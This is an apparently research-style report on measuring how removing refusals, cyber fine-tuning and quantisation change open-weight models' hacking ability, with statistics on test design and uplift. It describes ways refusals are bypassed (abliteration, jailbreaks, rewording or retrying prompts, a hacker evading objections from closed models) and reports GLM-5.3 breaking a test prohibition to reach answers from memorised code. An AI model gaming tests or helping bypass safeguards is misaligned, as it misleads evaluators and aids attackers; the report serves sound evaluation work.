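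The ranking also assumes that the attacker can try again, but a live system may lock accounts or block the attacker after a few failures. Wei and colleagues therefore scored that case on a single attempt, with no chance to retry or to rewrite prompts after a failure. Preparation, including self-training, then becomes relatively more valuable, though still expensive for an attacker with a small budget.

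A later AISI study, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, covers some of the same methods on much stronger models but doesn't train any of them. It found that letting models submit repeated answers improved results on all five non-cyber benchmarks it examined. On a set of difficult academic questions, resubmission added 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, and nine when it was not. Such feedback may explain part of the success of rewriting prompts, since an agent gets immediate confirmation of success when it captures a flag. The study also found that CTF scores were still rising at 50 million tokens for all ten models it covered. There is therefore more to gain without changing the weights than there was in 2025, though this doesn't settle how self-training would compare on a current model. The study recommends comparing generations of models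 at matched budgets over a wide range, which would also suit comparisons between an original model and its modified copy.

### Numerical precision

Developers usually release a model's weights as 16-bit numbers. People who run models on their own hardware often compress the weights to eight bits or fewer, a process called quantisation. This makes the model smaller and faster but also changes it slightly, so a test that compares a 16-bit original with a compressed modified copy measures the combined effect of the modification and the compression.

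Moderate compression seems to do little harm on short cyber tasks. García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks*, ran several Qwen models on ten CyberGym tasks, three times each, at different levels of precision. The successful runs, out of 30, were as follows:

| Model | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
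| Qwen3.5 27B | 18 | 17 | 19 |
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | 14 | 18 | 15 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 21 | 21 | not tested |

The compressed versions scored higher about half the time, so the differences look like chance. Even so, a tester who ran the original 35B model at 16 bits and an edited copy at 8 bits could see successes rise from 14 to 18 and wrongly credit the edit with a gain of more than a quarter.

Compression changed how quickly the models reached a solution, so the time limit matters. García-Carrasco and colleagues doubled CyberGym's one-hour limit because it cut off the slowest models more often than the others. Under a tight limit, a compressed copy could beat its original simply by running faster.

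Stronger compression can do serious damage that short tests miss. *NariQ* (2026) cites results for a 3-bit version of Qwen3.8-27B, which scored 96.9% on a mathematics test, compared with 97.7% for the 16-bit version. On DeepSWE, a programming benchmark whose tasks take about 150 tool calls on average, the 3-bit version solved 63% as many tasks as the 16-bit version. If a heavily compressed copy without refusals fails at long attacks, the compression may be the cause, not the edit that removed its refusals.

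Even on long tasks, the final score can stay the same when the model's behaviour changes. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) tested models compressed to four bits on τ²-bench, a simulation of customer service. The compressed agents called unavailable tools up to about 2.5 times as often, but task scores stayed flat because the benchmark allows ten failed calls per task and the agents usually recovered. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found something similar in programming, where four-bit compression hardly changed final accuracy, but the share of tasks on which one model, Devstral, tried to use its tool fell from 42% to between 21% and 27%. A modification could have similar side effects, which a tester who recorded only solved tasks would miss.

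### Bounded tasks and long attacks

Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) shows how much a model's measured capability can depend on the length of the task. Across three sets of tests, GLM-5.2 did best on bounded technical tasks, including three that required several steps of exploitation and a change of approach after an initial failure. It completed none of the attacks in CyScenarioBench, which have many dependent stages, although it often finished the reconnaissance or an early break-in. It also completed none of the open-ended research tasks on real software.

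Irregular found GLM-5.2's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but those three did better on the long scenarios. CAISI (2026) also judged GLM-5.2's cyber ability to be similar to that of Opus 4.6, as AISI did on its narrow tasks. Because the three evaluators used different tests and reached similar results, the estimate of overall ability is fairly reliable. Both AISI and Irregular found the model weaker on long attacks, so that result is unlikely to be due to one evaluator's set-up.

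GLM-5.3 did better, refusing none of Irregular's 13 long scenarios and completing three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). Only two months earlier, Kimi K3 had become the first open-weight model to complete a scenario, according to Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test*. Like OpenAI's best-of-12 score for gpt-oss, a count of scenarios completed at least once does not measure reliability, so a modification that made GLM-5.3 far more reliable on those three scenarios would leave its score at three.

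Comparisons with closed models need similar care. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios, but in a different assessment. The choice of scenarios alone can't explain so large a gap, but the ratio of the two scores would be meaningless.

### Scoring rules and broken rules

Whether a test shows any difference between two models can depend on what it counts as success. In García-Carrasco and colleagues' CyberGym runs, nearly every run they examined, including failed ones, named the faulty function and correctly explained the flaw. Success depended on turning that explanation into an input that crashed the program. A test that required only the explanation would have shown hardly any difference between a model with 4 billion parameters and one with 27 billion. It could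 also miss the effect of a modification that damaged a model's ability to build things but left its knowledge intact.

The choice of which tasks to count can even reverse the result. Hu (2026), in *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs*, compared 8-bit and 4-bit versions of two small models on how well they recovered when a tool temporarily failed. For Llama-3.1-8B under one of the five prompts, Hu scored the comparison in three ways:

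| Tasks counted | Result |
| --- | --- |
| For each version, the tasks it could do when no tool failed | 4-bit ahead by 17.5 points |
| The same tasks for both versions | No difference |
| The full process, including tasks a version could not do anyway | 8-bit ahead by 28.3 points |

The top row shows how a comparison can mislead when a model refuses some tasks, because the two versions then attempt different sets of tasks. A tester can count only the tasks both versions attempted, to see which recovers better, or count all tasks, to see which is more useful. Both questions are legitimate, but the tester should choose between them before seeing the results.

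A model can also earn points without using the skill the test is meant to measure. Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. A model that remembers the original code can compare the two versions to find the flaws. Pogorelec reports that remembered code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, although in some it only supported a finding the model had already made. Using remembered code broke no rules in these tests, and cutting off internet access would not prevent it. In separate tests, Irregular prohibited GLM-5.3 from writing out code from memory, but the model repeatedly did so and reached correct answers that way. A program that checked only the answers would have counted these runs as successes.

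Modifying a model could raise its test score without improving its hacking skill, which would distort a comparison with the original. This could happen in two ways. Fine-tuning on more open-source code could improve the model's memory of the test material without making it better at finding unfamiliar flaws. Removing refusals could make the model less inclined to obey prohibitions in general, including the rules of the test, so it would take more shortcuts. Irregular tested the official release of GLM-5.3, so its results don't show whether either effect occurs.

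Some benchmarks try to exclude shortcuts. In *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), a model must both capture a flag and pass a review to succeed. A separate AI agent reads the record of the run and rejects it if the model exploited a different, easier flaw or copied a known public exploit. This adds a source of error, because the judging agent can be wrong, but it keeps a model that is only better at finding ways around the task from scoring as a better exploit writer. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a broader check, in which testers study what the agents did during a run as well as whether they succeeded. For a modified model, the most informative transcripts would be those of tasks that it solved and the original did not.

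## Why a result for one model does not carry over to another

A comparison can use the same scaffold, budget and scoring rule for the original and the modified model and still reveal little about other models. Young (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, applied several refusal-removing edits to small open-weight models. For three of the models, Young compared scores before and after each edit on GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems. The changes, in percentage points, were these:

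| Model | Original score | Edit A | Edit B | Edit C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-7B | 44.58% | −0.23 | −4.47 | −0.99 |
| Mistral-7B | 48.52% | −0.23 | −0.15 | −0.91 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 70.89% | −0.38 | −18.81 | +1.51 |

The largest gain, 1.51 points, and the largest loss, 18.81 points, both occurred in Yi-1.5-9B. Edit B caused that loss but lowered Mistral-7B's score by only 0.15 points. Each change has a margin of error of nearly four points, so chance could easily explain the small gain but not the large loss.

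### One configuration fills one cell

Suppose a tester knew only three of these results: Mistral-7B after edits B and C, and Yi-1.5-9B after edit C. On Mistral-7B, edit B did 0.76 points better than edit C. If that difference held for every model, edit B would have raised Yi-1.5-9B's score by about 2.3 points, but it lowered the score by 18.8 points.

Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect depends on the combination and not just on the model and the edit separately. The effect E of modification e on model m in test t is a sum of several parts:

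E(m, e, t) = average + model + modification + test + interactions + chance

The model part is what a model tends to show under any modification, and the modification and test parts are defined the same way. A tester who runs one configuration gets only one value of E, so they can't divide it among these parts or tell how much E varies between models.

The test matters here too, since edit B cost Yi-1.5-9B only 1.6 points on MMLU.

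Running more tasks doesn't solve the problem. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, studied rankings of AI agents on 22 benchmarks, where some models do better in one scaffold and others in another. They measured reliability on a scale from 0 to 1, as the share of the measured differences that reflects lasting differences between the models. With n scaffolds and an unlimited number of tasks, the reliability R of a ranking is:

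R = V_model / (V_model + V_interaction / n)

V_model is the variance between models, and V_interaction is the variance due to specific combinations of model and scaffold. If the two are equal, a test with one scaffold cannot have a reliability above 0.5, however many tasks it includes, while a test with four scaffolds can reach 0.8. In the data that Hardy and colleagues analysed, unlimited tasks would have raised reliability by at most about 0.10. They did not study modifications, but the same reasoning applies if a test lacks variety in its models, because adding tasks makes the results for the tested models more precise without providing any for untested ones.

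Young made each edit in the table only once, so the loss of 18.81 points could have come from the combination of Yi-1.5-9B and edit B or from an unlucky run of the editing process. The only way to tell which is to repeat the edits.

### What differs between models

A model's original refusal rate limits how much an edit can raise its score by making it more willing. If the model would do as well on the tasks it refuses as on the others, the most it can gain this way is (1 − A) × C, the share of tasks it refuses times its success rate on the others. In the tests by Jones and colleagues, refusal rates on the same 20 challenges ranged from 3% to 100% across eight models. The rates also depended on the version of the test, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every challenge in the simple version but none in a more realistic one.

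The gain from training also depends on how often the model succeeded beforehand. Suppose that training doubles the odds of success on every task, for every model. A model that solved 2% of the tasks would then solve 3.9%, one that solved 50% would solve 67%, and one that solved 95% would solve 97.4%. The gain is about two points for the weakest and strongest models and 17 for the one in the middle. This effect probably explains some of the variation between published results.

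Size affects both refusals and ability. In *Willing but Unable*, the smallest model had few refusals to remove and little ability to unlock. But size doesn't reliably predict how well an edit will remove refusals. When Young applied one kind of edit to eight models, the number of refusals left, out of 100 harmful requests, ranged from 2 to 54. The largest model, with 12 billion parameters, kept the most. Part of this range comes from Young's use of a program that searched for typical refusal phrases and often counted an answer as a refusal because it came with a warning.

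None of Young's models had more than about 15 billion parameters, and none had a mixture-of-experts architecture, which uses only some of a model's weights for each word. Many of the largest open-weight models have this architecture. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a review of language-model research in psychology, warns that differences in architecture and training can make models behave differently even when they look alike.

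Developers also differ in how much cyber training they have already given their models. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.AI let GLM-5.3 practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developer of Beam, another recent model, kept exploit collections and malware code out of the training data and trained the model to refuse cyber requests. An edit that removes refusals would probably increase Beam's compliance with cyber requests more than GLM-5.3's, but give access to less skill. Further cyber training might add more to Beam, because its developer left more out. These are guesses from the training descriptions, and a test could prove them wrong.

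Finally, models represent refusal differently, so refusal overlaps with other abilities more in some models than in others. Across two dozen open-weight models, the type of safety training and the architecture were the most reliable predictors of the effects of an edit to remove refusal. Young also measured how much the edit changed the eight models' responses to harmless prompts. The average divergence ranged from 0.043 to 1.646 and was generally highest in the models that kept the most refusals after the edit.

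### The same kind of edit in two model families

In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Aleksander Fafuła tested how removing refusals affects a model's decisions on tasks unrelated to refusals. Fafuła had two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 30B, and a copy of each edited to remove refusals predict whether shares on the Warsaw Stock Exchange would rise or fall. Each of the four models made five predictions per week for each of 60 companies over 18 weeks, for a total of 21,600 across all four. The original models never refused, so any change was a side effect of the edit.

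| Change after the edit | Gemma 4 26B | Qwen3 30B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predictions of a rise | +12.2 points | +7.4 points |
| Average stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | −0.008 | +0.109 |
| Predictions with a one-week horizon | −0.2 points | −42.0 points |
| Length of the model's argument against its own decision | +4.0 words | +7.4 words |

Both edited models became more optimistic, the only one of Fafuła's three preregistered predictions that the results clearly confirmed. The 95% interval for the increase was 8.5 to 16.0 points for Gemma and 5.0 to 9.7 for Qwen. These intervals treat each week as one unit because all the decisions in a week depend on the same market news. The models' predictions did not improve, and no version beat the market.

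Stated confidence rose clearly in Qwen and fell in Gemma, and chance is an unlikely explanation for either change. But Gemma's average fell by less than a hundredth of the scale, so it is more accurate to say that its confidence barely changed than that the edit had opposite effects on the two models. The difference in time horizon is also weaker evidence than it looks. Gemma chose the one-week horizon more than 99% of the time with or without the edit, which left almost no room for an increase, though the share could have fallen as Qwen's did.

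The consistent result doesn't establish a general rule either. If the direction of the effect were random, two models would still agree half the time. The same person also edited both models, so another kind of edit might affect optimism differently.

Fafuła also found that a difference between two copies of a model can come from something other than the weights. The edited Gemma copy came with an outdated file for formatting prompts, which garbled the instructions the model received. Fafuła discarded those results and reran the edited model with the correct file. An earlier pilot had compared copies compressed in different ways, and its main finding did not hold up once both copies were compressed the same way.

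### How many runs one comparison needs

Measuring an effect precisely is hard enough for one model. Fasano and colleagues ran GLM-5.3 410 times on ExploitBench, with success near 12%. If a tester ran an edited copy just as often, and all the runs were independent, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be:

1.96 × √(2 × 0.12 × 0.88 / 410) ≈ 0.045

That is about 4.5 points. If the edit lowered the success rate from 12% to 9%, the tester would have only about a 29% chance of detecting the loss. Researchers usually plan for an 80% chance, which they call 80% power. The number of runs this requires for each model is:

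n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.12 × 0.88 + 0.09 × 0.91) / 0.03² ≈ 1,630

That is four times as many as Fasano and colleagues made. *evalci* (2026) presents software for this kind of calculation and cites earlier research showing that standard language-model test sets are too small for many of the effects that researchers report as significant.

The number of runs needed is probably higher than 1,630, because the runs aren't independent. ExploitBench has only 41 flaws, so 410 runs come to ten per flaw, and a model that fails on a flaw once is likely to fail on it again. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, gives the standard correction, which multiplies the variance by 1 + ρ(n − 1), where n is the number of runs per flaw and ρ is the correlation between runs on the same flaw. If ρ is 0.3, the variance is 3.7 times as large. The 410 runs are then equivalent to about 111 independent ones,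 the margin of error grows to 8.6 points, and the number of runs needed rises to about 6,000.

A tester can recover some of this precision by comparing the two models flaw by flaw. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains that if both models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, much of the variation between tasks cancels out when one model's score is subtracted from the other's. In the ExploitBench example, a correlation of 0.6 between the two models' success rates on each flaw would reduce the margin of error from 8.6 to 5.4 points. This is another reason to publish results for each task, since nobody can make this calculation from the two averages alone.

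Repeating the same tasks makes a test more precise, but only up to a point. In Miller's example of 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond, the smallest difference a tester could reliably detect is 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 with ten. By the same formula, unlimited answers would reduce it only to 6.6, because the 198 questions are a sample of all the questions someone could ask. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, add that more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

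### Predicting the effect on a new model

Medical researchers face a similar problem when a treatment works better in some trials than in others. Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, argue that the average effect is then an incomplete summary, and they propose a prediction interval for the effect in a new trial. Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, define a 95% prediction interval as one constructed by a method whose intervals contain the true effect in a similar new study 95% of the time. A confidence interval describes the uncertainty about the average effect, so it shrinks towards zero width as studies accumulate, but a prediction interval doesn't, because the true effects differ between studies.

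*When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* gives the usual formula. With models in place of medical studies, it is:

μ ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

Here μ is the estimated average effect, SE is the standard error of that average, and τ is the standard deviation of the true effects across models. The multiplier t comes from a distribution with k − 2 degrees of freedom, where k is the number of models.

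Results from a single model are not enough to calculate this interval. τ measures the spread between models, so more runs on the same model cannot provide an estimate of it. Two models give a spread, but k − 2 is then zero, so the formula has no value for t.

With only three models, a prediction interval can be calculated but is too wide to be useful. For edit B in Young's table, the average change is −7.8 points, τ is about 9.6, SE is about 5.6 and t is 12.7, which gives a prediction interval from about −149 to +133 points. Since scores can only lie between 0 and 100, this interval includes every possible change.

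If ten models had the same average and spread, the prediction interval would run from about −31 to +15 points, and the confidence interval for the average from −15 to −1. A researcher could then conclude that the edit lowers arithmetic scores on average, but could not predict whether it would lower the next model's score. The formula also assumes effects follow a bell curve, which is doubtful when one model loses 19 points and another loses almost nothing. Mátrai and colleagues warn that with few studies, a published 95% prediction interval may cover much more or much less than 95% of the true effects.

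The new model also has to be comparable to the ones already tested. Higgins and colleagues call this exchangeability, meaning that nobody could say in advance which models will show larger effects. GLM-5.3 has 743 billion parameters and extensive cyber training, so it is not exchangeable with three general-purpose models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. An interval calculated from such models would not apply to GLM-5.3 even if a hundred of them had been tested.

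### What a single result can establish

A result for one model can still refute a universal claim. Yi-1.5-9B's loss of 18.81 points refutes the claim that removing refusals never damages other abilities, even if that edit was an unlucky one. Similarly, the gains Zhuo and colleagues got from fine-tuning refute the claim that cyber training never makes an open-weight model better at CTFs.

If a modified model builds a working exploit under realistic conditions, people with that model and enough resources can build one, even if other models fail. A failure or a small gain, such as the one OpenAI got from modifying gpt-oss, doesn't show the most that modification can achieve, because another model could respond better to it.

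Attackers can choose among the available models, so a defender assessing the worst case needs to know about the most useful modified model. That model could be dangerous even if the average over all models is reassuring. One well-documented result can therefore justify a warning, but a claim that modifications are generally harmless needs evidence from many models.

But the highest of many results may be due to chance. Suppose a researcher tests an edit on 20 models, and it has no real effect on any of them. If the original and edited versions of each model get 410 independent runs apiece, with a success rate near 12%, the largest apparent gain will average about four points by chance alone. A researcher who reported only that model would give a false lower bound on the possible gain. Retesting the model with fresh runs would usually expose the mistake.

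Higgins and colleagues distinguish between testing whether an effect exists in at least one study and testing whether all effects have the same direction. A single strong result can show that an effect exists in one model. Showing that the effect has the same direction in all models requires results from many of them, and even then the usual tests often miss exceptions.

### A design that would support a general claim

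To support a general claim, a study would have to cover several model families. Three of the experiments described earlier used Qwen models: one in *Willing but Unable*, one by Isaac and Gervais, and one by Wei and colleagues. Different sizes of one family usually share much of their training, so three Qwen models provide less evidence than three unrelated ones. A reasonable minimum might be a smaller and a larger model from each of six families, some trained heavily on cyber tasks and some not.

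Each of the 12 models would need these versions:

| Version | Copies per model | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 1 | Baseline |
| Refusal-removing edit | 3 | Effect of removing refusals |
| Edit of a random pattern | 3 | Effect of changing the weights at all |
| Training on cyber tasks | 3 | Effect of cyber training |
| Equal training on ordinary programming | 3 | Effect of any further training |

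The three copies come from independent repetitions of the edit or training, which are needed because the outcome can vary between repetitions. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compared newer models with their predecessors and found that the effect of refusal removal differed between pairs of models, and that a difference could disappear with a second random seed.

Matched controls would also make the results easier to compare with later ones. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of how well models trained on filtered data withstand retraining, reported that earlier experiments were difficult to compare because their models, data and training settings all varied. One team had reported extensive retraining without giving the number of examples or training steps.

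Testers should put the same effort into eliciting each version's capabilities, because a better scaffold or a larger budget can raise a score more than a modification does. They could spend the same number of hours tuning each version on practice tasks, then run all of them on tasks that nobody used for tuning. They should also check that every copy receives exactly the same prompt, which would have caught the faulty file in Fafuła's experiment. It is better to draw the tasks from several cyber tests than from one. For rankings of models across varied tasks, Hardy and colleagues estimate that spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks would raise reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75.

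This plan requires 156 versions, so cost is a serious obstacle. Simple arithmetic shows where to save. Suppose that the true effect of an edit varies between models with a standard deviation of six points, that repeated edits of the same model vary by three, and that testing each edited copy adds an error of 2.3. With k models and r edits of each, the standard error of the average effect is:

√(6² / k + 3² / (k × r) + 2.3² / (k × r))

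The error is 1.8 points with three edits of each of 12 models, and 6.0 points with 36 edits of a single model, which costs about as much. Cutting the runs per copy to a third would raise the 12-model study's error from 1.8 to 1.9 points, while dropping half of the models would raise it to 2.6. A research team short of money should therefore cut runs first and models last.

Even the full study would give only a rough prediction for a thirteenth model. Under the same assumptions, the 95% prediction interval would extend about 14 points either side of the average, and would be somewhat wider if the two models in each family respond alike. *GYROval* cautions that with 11 to 20 models, common statistical tests give false alarms 8% to 12% of the time instead of the intended 5%. The testers could narrow the interval by using features measured before the modification, such as the original refusal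 rate and starting score. With 12 models, they could test only one or two such features, so they should choose them before seeing the results.

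## What a change in test score means for real attacks

Even a precise estimate of how a modification changes a model's test scores would not show how much it helps an attacker. That depends on what the attacker could do without the modified model:

uplift = P(success with the modified model) − P(success with the best alternative)

P is the probability that a particular attacker reaches a particular goal with the time and money they have. The best alternative could be the original model, another open-weight model, an account with a closed model, or ordinary hacking tools. Suppose an attacker has a 30% chance of success with the original model and a 40% chance with a modified copy. The modification adds ten percentage points if the original model is their best alternative, but only two if they could also use a closed model that gives them a 38% chance.

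The same comparison applies to training on cyber tasks, which only brought Zhuo and colleagues' 32B model up to the level of a larger model that anyone could already download. A modification that makes a model worse does little harm to an attacker who notices, because they can go back to the original.

### When the original model already helps

In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model's refusals depended heavily on the type of request. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 30 requests for help with activities such as sabotage, developing exploits and evading defences. Each request openly stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, because much of this work is otherwise legitimate. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals). It refused none of the ten exploit-development tasks CAISI gave it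 from ExploitBench, which allowed up to 300 messages each.

Removing GLM-5.2's refusals would therefore make it much more likely to answer the 30 requests, but no more likely to try to build the ten exploits. The first change would be of little use to an attacker who can leave out the criminal purpose and ask for the same technical work. But ten tasks are a small sample. A model that refused a quarter of these tasks would get through ten without a refusal about 6% of the time, so GLM-5.2 may occasionally refuse such tasks.

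Because CAISI relied on prompts alone, it describes its results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model. It did not test a copy without refusals, so the results can't show whether editing the model would change the quality of the exploits.

UK AISI and CAISI found much the same willingness in Kimi K3. It succeeded in one of ten attempts at the 32-step corporate network, and they concluded from this that it can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directs it and gives it initial access to the network. That conclusion is about the original model, so an attacker who downloads it already has this ability. A modification would have to make the model more skilled or more reliable to add much.

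The best closed models are more reliable on this test, and two of them completed the network in six and seven of ten attempts. But UK AISI and CAISI measured those models' full ability by turning off the system-level safeguards that ordinary customers face. Attackers might therefore get more from a weaker model that complies with their requests.

Safeguards on closed models don't always make much difference. Uren's *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* describes a hacker with little skill who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. The hacker gave vague instructions and claimed to be doing authorised security testing. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and the hacker got past each objection with milder wording. An equally capable open-weight model without refusals would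 have saved the hacker about ten rewordings. Uren thinks the hacker could now do as well with Qwen 3.6, which runs on the user's own machine, but reports no test of this.

### When removing refusals could still matter

The gain from removing refusals depends on how consistently the model refuses. If it refuses half the time at random, an attacker who asks five times has only a 3% chance of being refused every time. Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike says in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) that the safeguards of older open models are easy to overcome, and that starting a new session and trying again worked well enough for many groups.

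Repeating a request doesn't help an attacker if the model refuses it every time, as GPT-5.2 did in the tests by Jones and colleagues. Modifying the model would help much more in that case, but users can't modify GPT-5.2 or the models that refused every exploit request in *CyberDualEval*, because they are all closed.

Even rare refusals can be a nuisance when an AI agent works unattended. If an agent makes 100 requests to its model and each has a 1% chance of being refused, only 37% of runs finish without a refusal. If the chance is 0.1%, 90% of runs do. A test with 30 prompts could easily miss this difference. The difference matters less if the agent's scaffold automatically repeats refused steps, which would remove most of the benefit of editing the model.

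Attackers may also want a model that runs on their own hardware for privacy, since no company can then read their requests or close their account. The original open-weight model already offers this, so an edit adds privacy only if the original refuses work that the attacker would otherwise have to take to a monitored service. Hardware also limits who benefits. Running an edited GLM-5.3 at a workable speed takes an enormous amount of computing power, according to Tom's Hardware, and an attacker who rents that power gives up some privacy.

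### RAND's trial and its follow-up

The most direct evidence on uplift comes from a randomised trial that RAND ran for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) reports results for 157 participants, from novices to people with technical skills, half of whom had access to AI models. They worked on three attack chains, each covering an attack from start to finish, with challenges in network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

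RAND then gave the same challenges to AI agents, as Sperisen and colleagues describe. The two studies compare as follows:

| | Human trial | Agent study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who did the work | 157 people, half of them with AI | Claude Code, with minimal human oversight |
| Models | o3, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 |
| Group without AI | Yes | No |
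| Harder challenges | Almost nobody finished, with or without AI | All solved |
| Time | Up to eight hours | Under an hour per challenge |

Although the uplift was mostly not statistically significant, AI access raised the completion rate on the easiest chain by 18 percentage points for novices and five for technical participants. Novices gained most on the first questions of a chain, which Aguirre and colleagues interpret as a sign that AI helped them get started. Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but these differences were not significant either.

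The study could have found "no significant uplift" even if AI helped. If about 80 of the participants were novices, split evenly between the two groups, and 30% of those without AI finished the easiest chain, the margin of error on the difference would be about 20 percentage points. A real gain of 18 points could then easily fail to reach significance. The result is more informative for the harder chains, because hardly anyone finished them even with AI.

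The two studies reached different but compatible conclusions. Participants in the trial had to understand a chatbot's advice and act on it, whereas the agents used newer models and ran the commands themselves. RAND used simple prompts with no meaningful cyber knowledge, so a novice could probably have done the same.

One reason for caution about the agents' success is that the target systems had no active defenders. Another is that Sperisen and colleagues saw one model save time and money by building on another model's progress on the target, so at least one run was easier than a fresh attack. This head start matters more for the reported times and costs than for the general conclusion.

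Neither study tested a modified model. All the models were closed, so participants could not edit the weights. The trial does provide some indirect evidence about refusals. Half of the participants with AI met at least one refusal, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up messages. A model without refusals would have saved them time, but it probably would not have got them through the harder chains, because nearly everyone failed those, including the participants who met no refusals.

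To measure the uplift from a modification, researchers could randomly assign people to use the original or modified version of one open-weight model, in the same scaffold. If 50% of people succeeded with the original and 60% with the modified version, the trial would need about 385 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is almost five times as many as RAND recruited. Comparing agents working alone would be much cheaper, but it wouldn't account for people who give up after a refusal.

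### Counting modified models

Modified models have become much easier to find. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report from May 2026, counts more than 6,000 models edited to remove refusals on a large public repository, compared with about 600 in 2024. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, puts the number at more than 6,500 in July. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports more than 29,000 repositories in late September. The number is unlikely to have quadrupled in two months, so the last two counts probably used different criteria. The CBS count covers everything advertised as uncensored or without safeguards.

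None of these counts measures how many distinct or useful models exist. Several people can edit the same original, and one edited model can appear in several compressed formats. Each listing also counts equally, whether it is a small model from 2024 or an edited GLM-5.3, although their cyber abilities differ greatly.

Download counts are also a poor measure of real attacks. In May 2026, a repository that impersonated an OpenAI privacy tool recorded about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours. According to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026), the number was probably inflated to make the repository look trustworthy. Its files installed software that steals passwords and other data. Researchers found six more repositories with similar malicious code, including one whose name advertised an "uncensored" model. Anyone who downloaded that one to attack others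 could have had their own data stolen. Even a genuine download may come from an automated system or from a researcher who never uses the model in an attack.

Stokel-Walker found several modified models that their uploaders market for offensive cyber work, including one whose creators say it has produced working ransomware. That claim would be evidence of uplift only if someone had given the original model the same tasks and it had failed or refused. The article illustrates the danger with GLM-5.3's 12% success rate at building browser exploits, but Anthropic measured that rate on the unmodified model.

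Surveys of running systems come closer to measuring use. The security companies SentinelOne and Censys spent 293 days studying open models on computers that anyone could reach over the internet. According to a Reuters report carried by Newsmax, they found thousands of such systems and hundreds of cases in which someone had explicitly removed the guardrails. In about a quarter of cases, the researchers could read the model's standing instructions, and they judged that 7.5% of those could enable harmful activity. That is about 2% of all the models they observed.

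That 2% is a minimum, since the researchers could not read the instructions of the other three-quarters. But "harmful activity" covered fraud, hate speech and other abuses as well as hacking. The published figures also don't show how many of the models with harmful instructions had no guardrails. The two need not go together, because an original model can follow harmful instructions and a security researcher can run a modified one for legitimate work.

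Tests of whether modified models comply have a similar limit. CBS News reports that the nonprofit Tech Against Terrorism tested more than 130 models on requests that someone planning an attack might make. Every model without refusals failed, and editing Llama 3.1 8B to remove its refusals lowered its score from 97 to about 3 out of 100. The organisation says the test doesn't measure whether a person could act on the answers. Apart from one extremist chatbot, it found no evidence that terrorists or extremist groups were using the models.

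### Modified models in reported attacks

On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that attackers combine automated hacking frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell access to closed models. The NCSC says that none of the weaknesses they exploit are new, but that the frameworks make attacks faster, more thorough and more persistent at low cost. This is a form of uplift, but the NCSC attributes it to the frameworks together with the models, and neither Martin nor Johnson reports whether attackers had modified the open models.

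Other recent accounts name the models more precisely:

| Attack or attackers | Models | Modified weights? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Break-ins at 14 or more companies | Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 | No sign of it, closed models |
| Intrusion at Hugging Face, July 2026 | Unreleased OpenAI model | Not reported, safeguards off for a test |
| Fake models that steal passwords, November 2026 | GPT-5.4 | No sign of it, closed model |
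| Groups that CrowdStrike tracks | Various, including older open models | Not stated |

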